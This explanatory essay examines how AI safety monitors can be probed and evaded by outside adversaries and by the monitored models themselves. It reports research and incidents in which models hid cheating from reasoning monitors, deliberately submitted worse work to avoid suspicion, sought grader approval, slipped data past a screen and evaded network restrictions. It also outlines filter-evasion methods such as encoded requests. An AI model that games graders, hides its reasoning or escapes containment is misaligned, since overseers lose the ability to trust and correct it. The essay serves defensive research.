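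The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Even if Anthropic eventually banned every account, the average risk of a ban was no more than about 0.15% per exchange, far below the 1% in the example. Rate limits wouldn't have helped much either. With 20,000 accounts and a limit of 100 queries a day on each, an adversary could send 261,000 queries in just over three hours.

Large networks of accounts leave patterns that a defender can detect. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and that it noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still under way. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts, tightened some of its identity checks and begun sharing technical evidence with other AI companies. An adversary who needs only a few thousand queries would be much harder to spot than one who needs millions.

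Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest a sensible way to measure how much bans slow an attacker. One group of testers tries to get past the monitor. Their accounts stay open, but the researchers record each time a tester would have been banned. A second group measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. The researchers then add that time to the first group's total for each ban. For example, 90 bans would add three hours if a new account takes two minutes to get, and about six months if it takes two days.

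### Delay and speed

When a defender responds to an attack, the attacker may notice. Tao Stein, Erdong Chen and Karan Mangla described this as a cycle in a paper on Facebook's security system. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* explains that the attack first runs unhindered, then the defender detects it and prepares a response, and then the response makes the attack ineffective. The last phase begins when the attacker realises this and starts to change the attack. The longer the attacker takes to notice, the longer the response keeps working.

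A defender can prolong that period by delaying visible enforcement, so that the timing of a ban doesn't show what triggered it. If a company waits until the end of each week to ban the accounts it caught, an adversary who sent 200 probes that week learns only that at least one of them triggered the ban. A delay might also have made it harder to learn from the stateful defences that Feng and colleagues tested, since those reacted immediately.

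Delay works better for bans than for blocks. A chatbot can't give someone dangerous instructions now and withdraw them next week, so it has to refuse at once, and the refusal reveals the monitor's decision. But delaying a ban by a week allows someone who sends 1,000 probes a day to send up to 7,000 more, each of which might reveal something about the monitor itself. A defender has to weigh that against what an immediate ban would reveal about how the company detects probing.

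Repairs, by contrast, should come as soon as possible. Suppose an adversary needs S hours to find a new evasion, and it works for L hours before the defender fixes it. If the adversary starts a new search only after each fix, the share of time in which they have a working evasion is

L / (S + L)

Testers found only one high-risk attack against the final version of Cunningham and colleagues' classifier, and it took them 30 hours. If each new evasion takes that long to find (S = 30) and each repair takes three weeks, roughly what Anthropic needed for Fable 5 in June 2026, the adversary would have a working evasion 94% of the time. With repairs in 24 hours, that falls to 44%. Both figures would be higher for an adversary who searches for the next evasion while still using the last one.

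Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI company that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It finds them through its own classifiers, online reports and a bounty programme, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay. SpamAssassin's frequent rule updates and antivirus companies' sharing of malware samples serve the same purpose.

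Some evidence suggests that fast repairs work for language models. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several ways of updating a defence after a few examples of a new jailbreak, and found that they sharply reduced the jailbreak's success rate, generally more so with more examples. Updating a guard model worked noticeably better against variants of the jailbreak than looking for particular text patterns or for similarity to known examples. The updates also generally led to more refusals of harmless requests, so patching quickly and often may annoy users.

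Frequent retraining can also reduce the need for human labelling. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested detectors that learned from their own verdicts on new traffic instead of from human labels, and found that they performed worse when retrained less often. With real labels, a small detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless requests. Meta's existing PromptGuard detector caught 86.9% at the same false-positive rate. The two are different models, so retraining may not explain the whole gap. That false-positive rate is also about 20 times the share of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged.

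All of these repairs depend on the defender finding out about the evasion. If a jailbreak spreads online, the company will probably learn about it within days. But a jailbreak that a single group keeps to itself leaves only a record of requests that the monitor classified as harmless, and it may keep working until the company changes that part of the boundary for some other reason.

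## What changes when the monitored AI is the one probing?

An AI system run by its own developer can also learn how its monitor works, and bans, rate limits and identity checks don't deter it. It can read about the monitor in its training data, learn from the monitor's verdicts during training, or try different actions while it runs and see which ones the monitor stops.

### Reading about the monitor

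AI developers publish much about how they monitor their models. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes on a model's activations to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Later models may well train on pages like this unless developers filter them out. A model can learn from this page what kind of monitoring to expect, but not where a monitor's decision boundary lies.

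A model with such knowledge might not act on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question, whether OpenAI's o3 had learned to please its grader. They use "grader" for the automated process that scores a model's work, and they include monitors in deployment. Ordinary tests can't settle this question, because a model that wants to please the grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

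The researchers made two copies of the model and trained them on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Telling the model this in a prompt might not have worked, because it could have disbelieved the claim or recognised a test. Both copies then faced a programming task where they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

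| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The versions came from one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader's supposed preference changed the earlier version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely on average to side with the grader, though not evenly. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' responses changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it more likely that training had made o3 sensitive to graders in particular,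 not just to documents.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also probably overstate the effect of seeing this material in ordinary training data, because the researchers trained each copy on a collection of documents that all made the same point. A few web pages among trillions of words should have a weaker effect.

A model may also work out what its grader rewards without any documents. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered during training how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it used its own behaviour to infer what training had rewarded. It also avoided behaviour that training might reinforce and asked for some of its outputs to be left out of training, so it didn't always use such reasoning to get away with misbehaviour.

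### Learning from a million verdicts

If a developer uses a monitor's verdicts as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, the model can query the monitor many times. If training lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step the model makes 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, the monitor returns just over a million verdicts. That is several times the number of queries Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed.

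A monitor can fail even when nobody intends to evade it. For example, a model might have three ways of handling a hard programming problem. It can attempt an honest solution, which passes the automated tests 30% of the time. It can also cheat the tests and mention this in its written reasoning, or cheat without mentioning it. Both kinds of cheating always pass. A pass earns 1 point, and a monitor that reads the reasoning deducts 1 point for every cheat it finds there. The average rewards are therefore 0.3 for honest work, 0 for open cheating and 1 for hidden cheating.

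In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that use each approach after t steps is proportional to

starting share × e^(0.1 × reward × t)

If hidden cheating starts out very rare, the shares develop like this:

| Training steps | Honest | Open cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 77.6% | 17.3% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 30.8% | 1.5% | 67.6% |

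The penalty appears to work at first, with total cheating falling from 50% to about 22% after 50 steps. But after 100 steps, cheating has risen to 69%. The monitor flags fewer attempts throughout, so a developer who watched only the flags would think training was still going well.

The numbers are invented, and real training is much messier. For instance, if honest work passed nearly every time, hidden cheating would become more common very slowly. But researchers at OpenAI saw the same general pattern in a real model.

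### OpenAI's experiment with penalised reasoning

Reasoning models such as o3 write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study of how useful this text is to a monitor. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks whose automated tests it could cheat, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating. Although GPT-4o was the weaker model, it could still detect cheating, and it did far better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions.

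Baker and colleagues then trained the model with a lower reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. They recommended that developers avoid applying strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought, even though this means tolerating some misbehaviour that a penalty might have removed. They called this drawback a "monitorability tax".

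Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately produced a similar failure in a much smaller model (7 billion parameters), then tried to repair it. They trained the model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They identified the cheats with a second set of tests that the model never saw. In the version they chose to repair, the monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of the other attempts, so a flag was weak evidence that the model had *not* cheated. They chose that version because it often hid its failures, so it shows how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is.

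Their repair used no verdicts from any monitor. It rewarded the model when its reasoning was informative about what it went on to do. For attempt i at a problem x, with reasoning z_i and output o_i, the reward is

(1 / length of o_i) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log(average of P(o_i | x, z_k) over all n attempts)]

The first term measures how likely the model is to produce that output after its own reasoning, and the second measures how likely it is after the reasoning from a typical attempt at the same problem. If the reasoning is so vague that it could have led to any of the outputs, the two terms are about equal and the reward is close to zero.

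A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code in which innocent-sounding phrases stand for particular cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalized the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

| Version of the model | Cheats flagged | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| After training to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
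| Repaired, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The last version is the most useful of the three if cheating is rare, because it raises so few false alarms. Rewarding the model just for writing more brought the detection rate to only 3.9%, so the improvement didn't come from longer reasoning. Still, the monitor missed almost two-thirds of the repaired model's cheats. Anwar and colleagues also accept that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to selectively hide its reasoning.

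### Does reasoning stay readable if nobody penalises it?

Following Baker and colleagues' advice removes one source of pressure, but others remain, such as developers' preference for short reasoning because it is cheaper. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly and had another model rate the completeness and clarity of its reasoning from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The drop was modest, but it happened with no monitor to evade. Their repair method recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length.

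Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined earlier reports that this happens by itself early in training. They found that the effect depends strongly on the training data, including its variety, and that a model can get better at reasoning without becoming more transparent. They attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt. They found less evidence that the model relied more on its written reasoning, so a better monitorability score doesn't necessarily mean that the text more accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

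OpenAI became more pessimistic about chain-of-thought monitoring during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models could do little to deliberately shape their reasoning text, which would make it hard for them to hide anything there. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that ability. It also found that stronger base models (models before any reinforcement learning) can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

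The two findings are compatible because the first describes models at the time and the second describes how they are changing. In the invented example above, the model could hide its cheating because it could cheat without writing about it. A model that has to plan a complicated cheat in words can't do that, but a stronger model might not need to write the plan down. The OpenAI team calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

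### Monitors that only measure

A developer can use some monitors in training and reserve others for checking how the model behaves. The unseen tests in Anwar and colleagues' experiment provided this kind of check. Without them, the model would have appeared to cheat very rarely, because the monitor flagged almost nothing.

Keeping a monitor out of training makes the cheating it detects harder to fix. If it catches the model cheating 200 times, the developer can't train the model on those verdicts and has to find and fix the cause instead, perhaps by repairing the tests that made cheating possible. That is slower, and sometimes the developer won't find the cause. The held-out monitor also has to be substantially different from the ones used in training, because similar classifiers share many mistakes.

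A held-out monitor does not stay independent forever either. If a developer trains several models and releases the one with the best monitor results, the monitor has influenced the choice, even though no model was trained on its verdicts.

Choosing the model with the best monitoring score partly selects for luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that each cheat on 5% of tasks, and a perfect monitor checks 200 tasks per model. The average model will cheat about 10 times, but the luckiest will typically cheat only about 5 times. If the developer picks that model and publishes its score, the reported cheating rate will be about 2.5%, half the true rate. Testing the chosen model again on fresh tasks corrects this.

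Fresh tasks don't help if the model cheats in a way the monitor can't recognise. Suppose the monitor passes every honest model and one in ten of the models that cheat. If 10 of 100 candidates cheat, 91 will pass, and only 1 of those will be a cheating model. If 90 cheat, 19 will pass, and 9 of those will be cheating models, so a developer who picks one of the 19 has nearly an even chance of choosing a model that cheats. A held-out monitor is therefore least trustworthy when the developer's training methods usually produce models that cheat and the developer keeps adjusting those methods until a model passes.

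Using a monitor to choose between models also makes it less reliable, but much more slowly than training against it does. Choosing one model out of 20 conveys at most log₂(20), or about 4.3, bits of information, while a million binary verdicts during training can convey up to a million bits. A handful of such choices probably does little damage, but a developer who consults the same monitor after every small change to the training method for a year should start trusting it less.

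Højmark and colleagues' findings point to a weakness that holding monitors out can't fix. A model that has learned to please graders in general may try to satisfy one it has never encountered. The researchers cite a case from Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. Although it had no verdicts from the checker it imagined to learn from, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

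Models don't always write down their reasoning about a grader. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without discussing the grader. Good results on safety tests can't distinguish a model like this from one that would behave just as well unobserved.

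### Trying things while running

Outside training, a model's weights stay fixed, so an AI agent can retain what it learns about a monitor only in its working text, its notes or its messages to other agents. It may still get many attempts. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model a screen for harmful training data to practise against, and with enough attempts the model got such data through.

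The developer has some advantages that an email provider or antivirus company lacks. It can record everything the agent does, stop it mid-task, and rerun the same model in the same situation to see whether it does the same thing.

OpenAI needed some of these powers in September 2026, when a research model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring detected the unusual behaviour, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The monitor worked in this case, but one detected incident is little evidence of how many a monitor would miss.

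OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes combining model alignment, isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the document, OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test their containment to find gaps. The models try to reach the real internet, leave their restricted environment or communicate with other isolated agents. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

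These models are probing because OpenAI told them to, as a form of red teaming. The company concedes that even several layers of isolation may not hold against more capable models. It also has to handle the test results carefully. A record of which attempts worked helps engineers close the gaps, but if it entered a later model's training data, that model could learn about its own containment in far more detail than any published page provides.

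## Can a monitor be built that needs no secrecy?

A monitor that needed no secrecy would keep catching harmful inputs even after an adversary had studied its rules, weights and threshold. Testing can't show that a monitor does this, because an adversary may find an attack that the testers missed. A mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind. Researchers have such proofs for some image classifiers, but only for very small changes to the image.

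### A guarantee that survives publication

Randomised smoothing is one way to get a proof. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a change to the image can be while the returned label is still guaranteed to stay the same.

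Suppose the possible verdicts are "flag" and "accept", and the classifier flags a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. The system will then also flag every image within a distance R of the original, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here R is called the certified radius, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

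The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the facts. Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Of all the classifiers that flag 90% of the original cloud, the one that flags least of the moved cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even that one still flags a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which is about 68% for r = 0.4 and falls to 50% only at r = 0.64. The majority verdict therefore can't change before then. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, and an adversary who knows the classifier, the noise level and the theorem gains no way around it.

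But the radius is small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1 can alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. In their results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph, the guarantee quickly runs out as changes get larger.

| Size of change | Images with a guaranteed correct verdict | Unaltered images classified correctly |
|---:|---:|---:|
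| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to estimate p by sampling. If the classifier flags all 100 of 100 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If it flags all 1,000 of 1,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.23, but few companies would want to run a chatbot's monitor 1,000 times on every message.

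A worse problem for text is that distance has little to do with meaning. Someone can ask for the same dangerous instructions in another language without repeating a single word, which puts the new request outside any small radius. Adding one word can also change the meaning completely, as when "mustard" becomes "mustard gas". A monitor that gave the same verdict whenever two texts differed by one word would be wrong about one of those.

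The theorem also applies to wrong decisions, so if a smoothed monitor accepts a harmful input by a clear majority, it is certain to accept slightly altered versions of that input too.

### How well do exposed classifiers do?

A classifier may resist more attacks than anyone can prove it resists. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by how well they perform against attackers with full access to them. Its standard test combines several attacks, and the project's paper, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular models.

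The main test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The top model in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones. An ordinary classifier on the same list correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones.

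A defence can still be useful when attackers have full access to it, and defences have improved. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the best entry from 2018 scores 44% under attack, the best from 2020 scores 66%, and the 2024 record is 74%. But those scores are for easy images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leading entry gets 75.22% of unaltered images right and only 42.66% under attack.

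Even these scores may be too high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since someone may find a stronger attack. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% on the standard test, which would have put it first, until a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the same leaderboard, argues that scores for one type of small change may also hide weaknesses to others.

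Robust classifiers also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. Across four tests, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model gets 0.5% of images wrong, while the most robust one gets 6.3% wrong. An error rate like that on harmless requests would be too high for a chatbot's monitor.

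Salvatore and colleagues have a geometric explanation for why the problem has lasted more than a decade. The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of cats vary in roughly 20. The network's "cat" region therefore contains an enormous number of images that no person would call a cat, and almost any other image lies close to that region. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust networks had regions far larger than they should be. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove that shrinking the regions would fix the problem.

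It is hard to say whether text monitors would do better or worse than image classifiers against attackers with full access. An image attacker must keep the change nearly invisible, whereas someone disguising a request can change every word. But an image attacker can adjust thousands of numbers freely, while a disguised request still has to make sense to the chatbot and get a useful answer.

### Is it easier to spot manipulation?

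A classifier that can't be sure what an altered image shows might still detect the tampering and refuse to classify the image. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting the tampering is easier than classifying the image correctly by only about a factor of two.

Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

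1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector doesn't reject, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 yields a detector that withstands changes of ε.

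The search would take far too long to run in practice. But Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by spending more time on each image, so a detector deserves suspicion if it implies a classifier far better than any known. One published detector was supposed to handle 75% of images correctly under changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, mostly because their developers hadn't tested them against attackers who adapted. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

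For a monitor, this means that abstaining on suspicious inputs helps but probably won't make up for a weak classifier. The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of edited words is one such distance, but, as with smoothing, it is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

### What do the impossibility theorems prove?

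Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filtering a language model can't work even in principle. They consider a filter that reads only the model's outputs and blocks those with a forbidden meaning. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded answer is as forbidden as the plain one if the user can decode it.

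Suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Some code then turns forbidden outputs into permitted ones, so judging by the text alone, any permitted output could be a forbidden answer that the user can decode. By the second assumption, the filter must then block all the permitted outputs too. The filter must therefore block everything or nothing.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to a filter that must block anything that could be a forbidden message to somebody. With the right codebook, a weather forecast could stand for a nerve gas recipe, though it almost never does. A filter based on probabilities can let the forecast through and nearly always be right.

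The proof also doesn't cover filters that can see the user's request or read the model's internal activations. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge both gaps but expect such filters to have their own difficulties. Cunningham and colleagues' final system uses both the request and the activations.

Glukhov and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Antivirus companies have worked with this limit for decades, and their products still stop most of the malware in laboratory tests.

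Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different theorem, about filters for requests. Their filter has no access to the internals of the model it guards and is much faster than that model, which is realistic because a company usually wants its monitor to be cheaper to run than its chatbot. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. The creator of such a puzzle can solve it quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of time, however many computers they use.

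One such puzzle is to square a number r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, a solver has to do ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, and so can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. A real puzzle uses primes so large that nobody else can find them.

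In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. The adversary encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key.
2. The result looks like random digits. Writing any innocent prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and the adversary lets the digits make those choices.
3. A specially constructed model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
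4. The filter is too fast to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt is indistinguishable from an innocent one.

So no general recipe can produce a fast, reliable filter for every possible model, though filters could still work for the models people actually use. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behavior may be contrived, since somebody would have to build it to look for hidden requests. Yet they conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", which goes well beyond what a worst-case theorem can support. A company can't use such a theorem to estimate whether evasion will succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten million.

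They reply that weaknesses that looked contrived have proved real before. In 2016, for example, someone stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

The theorems are most worrying when the model itself helps defeat the filter. Ball and colleagues prove that if a model and a user share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. This concerns a developer who suspects its own AI system of hiding things, but it matters much less for a company whose chatbot shares no secret key with the people who try to trick it.

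### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Even a monitor that judged each message perfectly would miss a harmful project split into harmless requests. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a defence against this would need. In the paper's model, a conversation lasts up to N turns, and at each turn the defender either answers or refuses.

Answering the same request can help a harmless user in one conversation and complete a harmful project in another. A defender who sees only the latest request has to treat both cases alike, and so must either refuse the harmless user or let the harmful project succeed. Remembering a fixed number of recent requests doesn't solve this in general, because the request that distinguishes the two cases may have come earlier.

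La Malfa and colleagues therefore add what they call a watchman, a running record that the defender updates at every turn. They prove that a defender with a suitable record can prevent every harmful completion and still be useful. The guarantee holds against any strategy, including that of an attacker who knows exactly how the defender works. It has four conditions:

- The record always distinguishes points where answering is safe from points where it could lead to harm.
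- Harmless users never need an answer at a point where answering could lead to harm.
- Refusing every request is itself safe.
- At each safe point, a single answer is useful to every harmless user who might be there.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A toxicology student and a poisoner might send exactly the same messages, and the defender then has to refuse both or help both. Memory lets a monitor use earlier context, but the monitor still can't determine what someone intends to do with an answer.

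A monitor can keep track of relevant pieces of information without using much space. Tracking m pieces may need 2^m different states, which is over a million for 20 pieces, but the monitor can store any one of those states as 20 yes-or-no entries. Recognising a dangerous combination can be much harder. If any selection from 30 remembered pieces might be the harmful one, and the monitor can only test selections one at a time, it may need 2^30 tests, or about a billion. But if adding pieces never makes a harmful collection harmless, a single test of the whole collection is enough. This assumption seems fair for most dangerous knowledge.

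An imperfect monitor becomes less reliable as conversations get longer. If it misses an unsafe point with probability at most δ, the chance of failure over N turns is at most Nδ. With δ = 1%, the chance of failure over 20 turns could be as high as 20%. The 1% limit has to hold for every unsafe conversation history, not just on average, because an attacker can aim for the rare conversations that the monitor gets wrong.

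La Malfa and colleagues also trained language models to defend against such attacks, though this training doesn't guarantee protection. On tasks held out of training, an untrained attacker's success rate fell from 17% to 7.7% against one model and from 63% to 48.5% against another. On a separate set of prompts, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for the first model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for the second. These practical defences are still far from the zero failures in the theorem.

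The proof also assumes that the defender sees the whole history. The proof can treat coordinated attackers as one person, but only if the defender knows that their messages belong together. If someone spreads a project over several accounts, or over two companies' chatbots, each monitor sees only part of the history.

### Relying less on classification

A defender can also depend less on the monitor's verdict being right. One way is to use signals that are hard to fake, such as the sender reputation that email providers use. These remain useful after publication because knowing what the defender checks doesn't make the signals easier to produce.

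Computation can be such a signal. Ball and colleagues mention puzzles, first proposed in 1992, that make a sender spend computing time on each email. If each email took ten seconds of work, someone who sent 100 a day would need about 17 minutes of computer time, and a spammer who sent a million would need 116 days. But the signal works only if adversaries have to use their own resources, and a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers would need only about 17 minutes on each, the same as the honest sender.

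Another approach is to limit what an action can do, regardless of how the monitor labels it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control, an old method in computer security. The system treats some users and sources as trusted and restricts what the others can affect. In Man and colleagues' example of the altered rent notice, the bank could let the AI agent pay only recipients the user had already approved. The payment to the attacker would then fail even if the monitor did not flag it.

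Such a limit can be completely public. An attacker who learns that an agent can spend at most $500 a day can plan to steal $500, but can't use the knowledge to steal more. Knowing a monitor's boundary can help an attacker do more harm, because an input just inside it may be as harmful as one just outside. Limits do inconvenience users, since someone with a new landlord has to approve the new account before the agent can pay rent.

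Limiting a chatbot in this way is harder because the harm may lie in the text itself. The strictest option that Glukhov and colleagues discuss is to allow only inputs and outputs that the company has approved in advance. The model then becomes a large lookup table, which is safe but not very useful. Even then, the company would have to check whether approved answers are harmful in combination, and 1,000 answers can form about 166 million groups of three.

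The last approach is to remove the dangerous capability, so that evading the monitor gives an attacker nothing dangerous. Training a model to refuse doesn't achieve this. Ball and colleagues cite research finding that one common training method taught a model to avoid toxic material without removing what the model had learned about it. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, or send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, though sending requests to a weaker model still depends on a classifier to recognise the risky ones.

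Leaving material out works best for specialised knowledge that few people need and that a model couldn't easily work out or look up. It is much less suitable for hacking, because a model uses the same ability to find security flaws whether someone wants to fix them or exploit them. A developer can't remove that ability only for attackers.

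## What does secrecy cost, and who should be told what?

A defender whose monitor depends on secrecy will usually keep at least its weights and threshold private. This hides them from honest people as well as adversaries. A user whose message the monitor wrongly blocks may never learn why, and outsiders have to take the defender's word for how well the monitor works.

### What outsiders can't see

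Suppose a chatbot company truthfully reports that its monitor flags 0.1% of harmless requests, or 1,000 in a million. Nurses asking about overdoses send 2,000 of those million requests, and the monitor flags 400 of them. The false-positive rate is 20% for the nurses and about 0.06% for everyone else. The published average doesn't show this difference, and each nurse sees only her own refusals. A researcher might find the problem in a day by running a few hundred test questions, but only if the company allowed it.

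Secrecy also makes a wrong decision hard to appeal. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, imagine a program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend if paroled. Someone may have mistyped the number of earlier arrests, or a government database may omit an informal job. An item labelled "good behaviour in prison" could be a count of broken rules or a guard's opinion. Prisoners can point out such problems only if they know what information the program uses, not just that it rated them "high risk".

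Claims of effectiveness are also hard to check. Gmail's claim that it blocks 99.9% of spam, for example, comes without a false-positive rate. A clean record can mean that a monitor has defeated every attack or that nobody has seriously attacked it, and a customer can't tell which without knowing what testers tried.

Cofone and Strandburg point out that secrecy can hide a badly designed system, and that the people who run it have reasons to exaggerate the danger of disclosure. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. Anyone who knew the rule could pass by subscribing, so the company has a reason to hide it. But the company would do better to use grades in software engineering courses. It could disclose that rule freely, because the practical way to get good grades is to learn the subject.

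### The legal argument about gaming

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the thing it is supposed to estimate. For example, if an insurer rewards exercise, someone who puts their fitness tracker on the dog instead of taking up running is gaming the system. Evading a safety monitor is gaming in this sense, because the input looks different but is still harmful.

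Bambauer and Zarsky list reduced transparency among the ordinary ways to resist gaming, along with changing the model often and relying on facts that people can't easily alter. One reason to resist gaming is that it shifts the burden of mistakes onto other people. US police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on interstate highways listed suspicious signs such as a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A large drug ring can learn the list and tidy its cars, but innocent drivers have no reason to study it.

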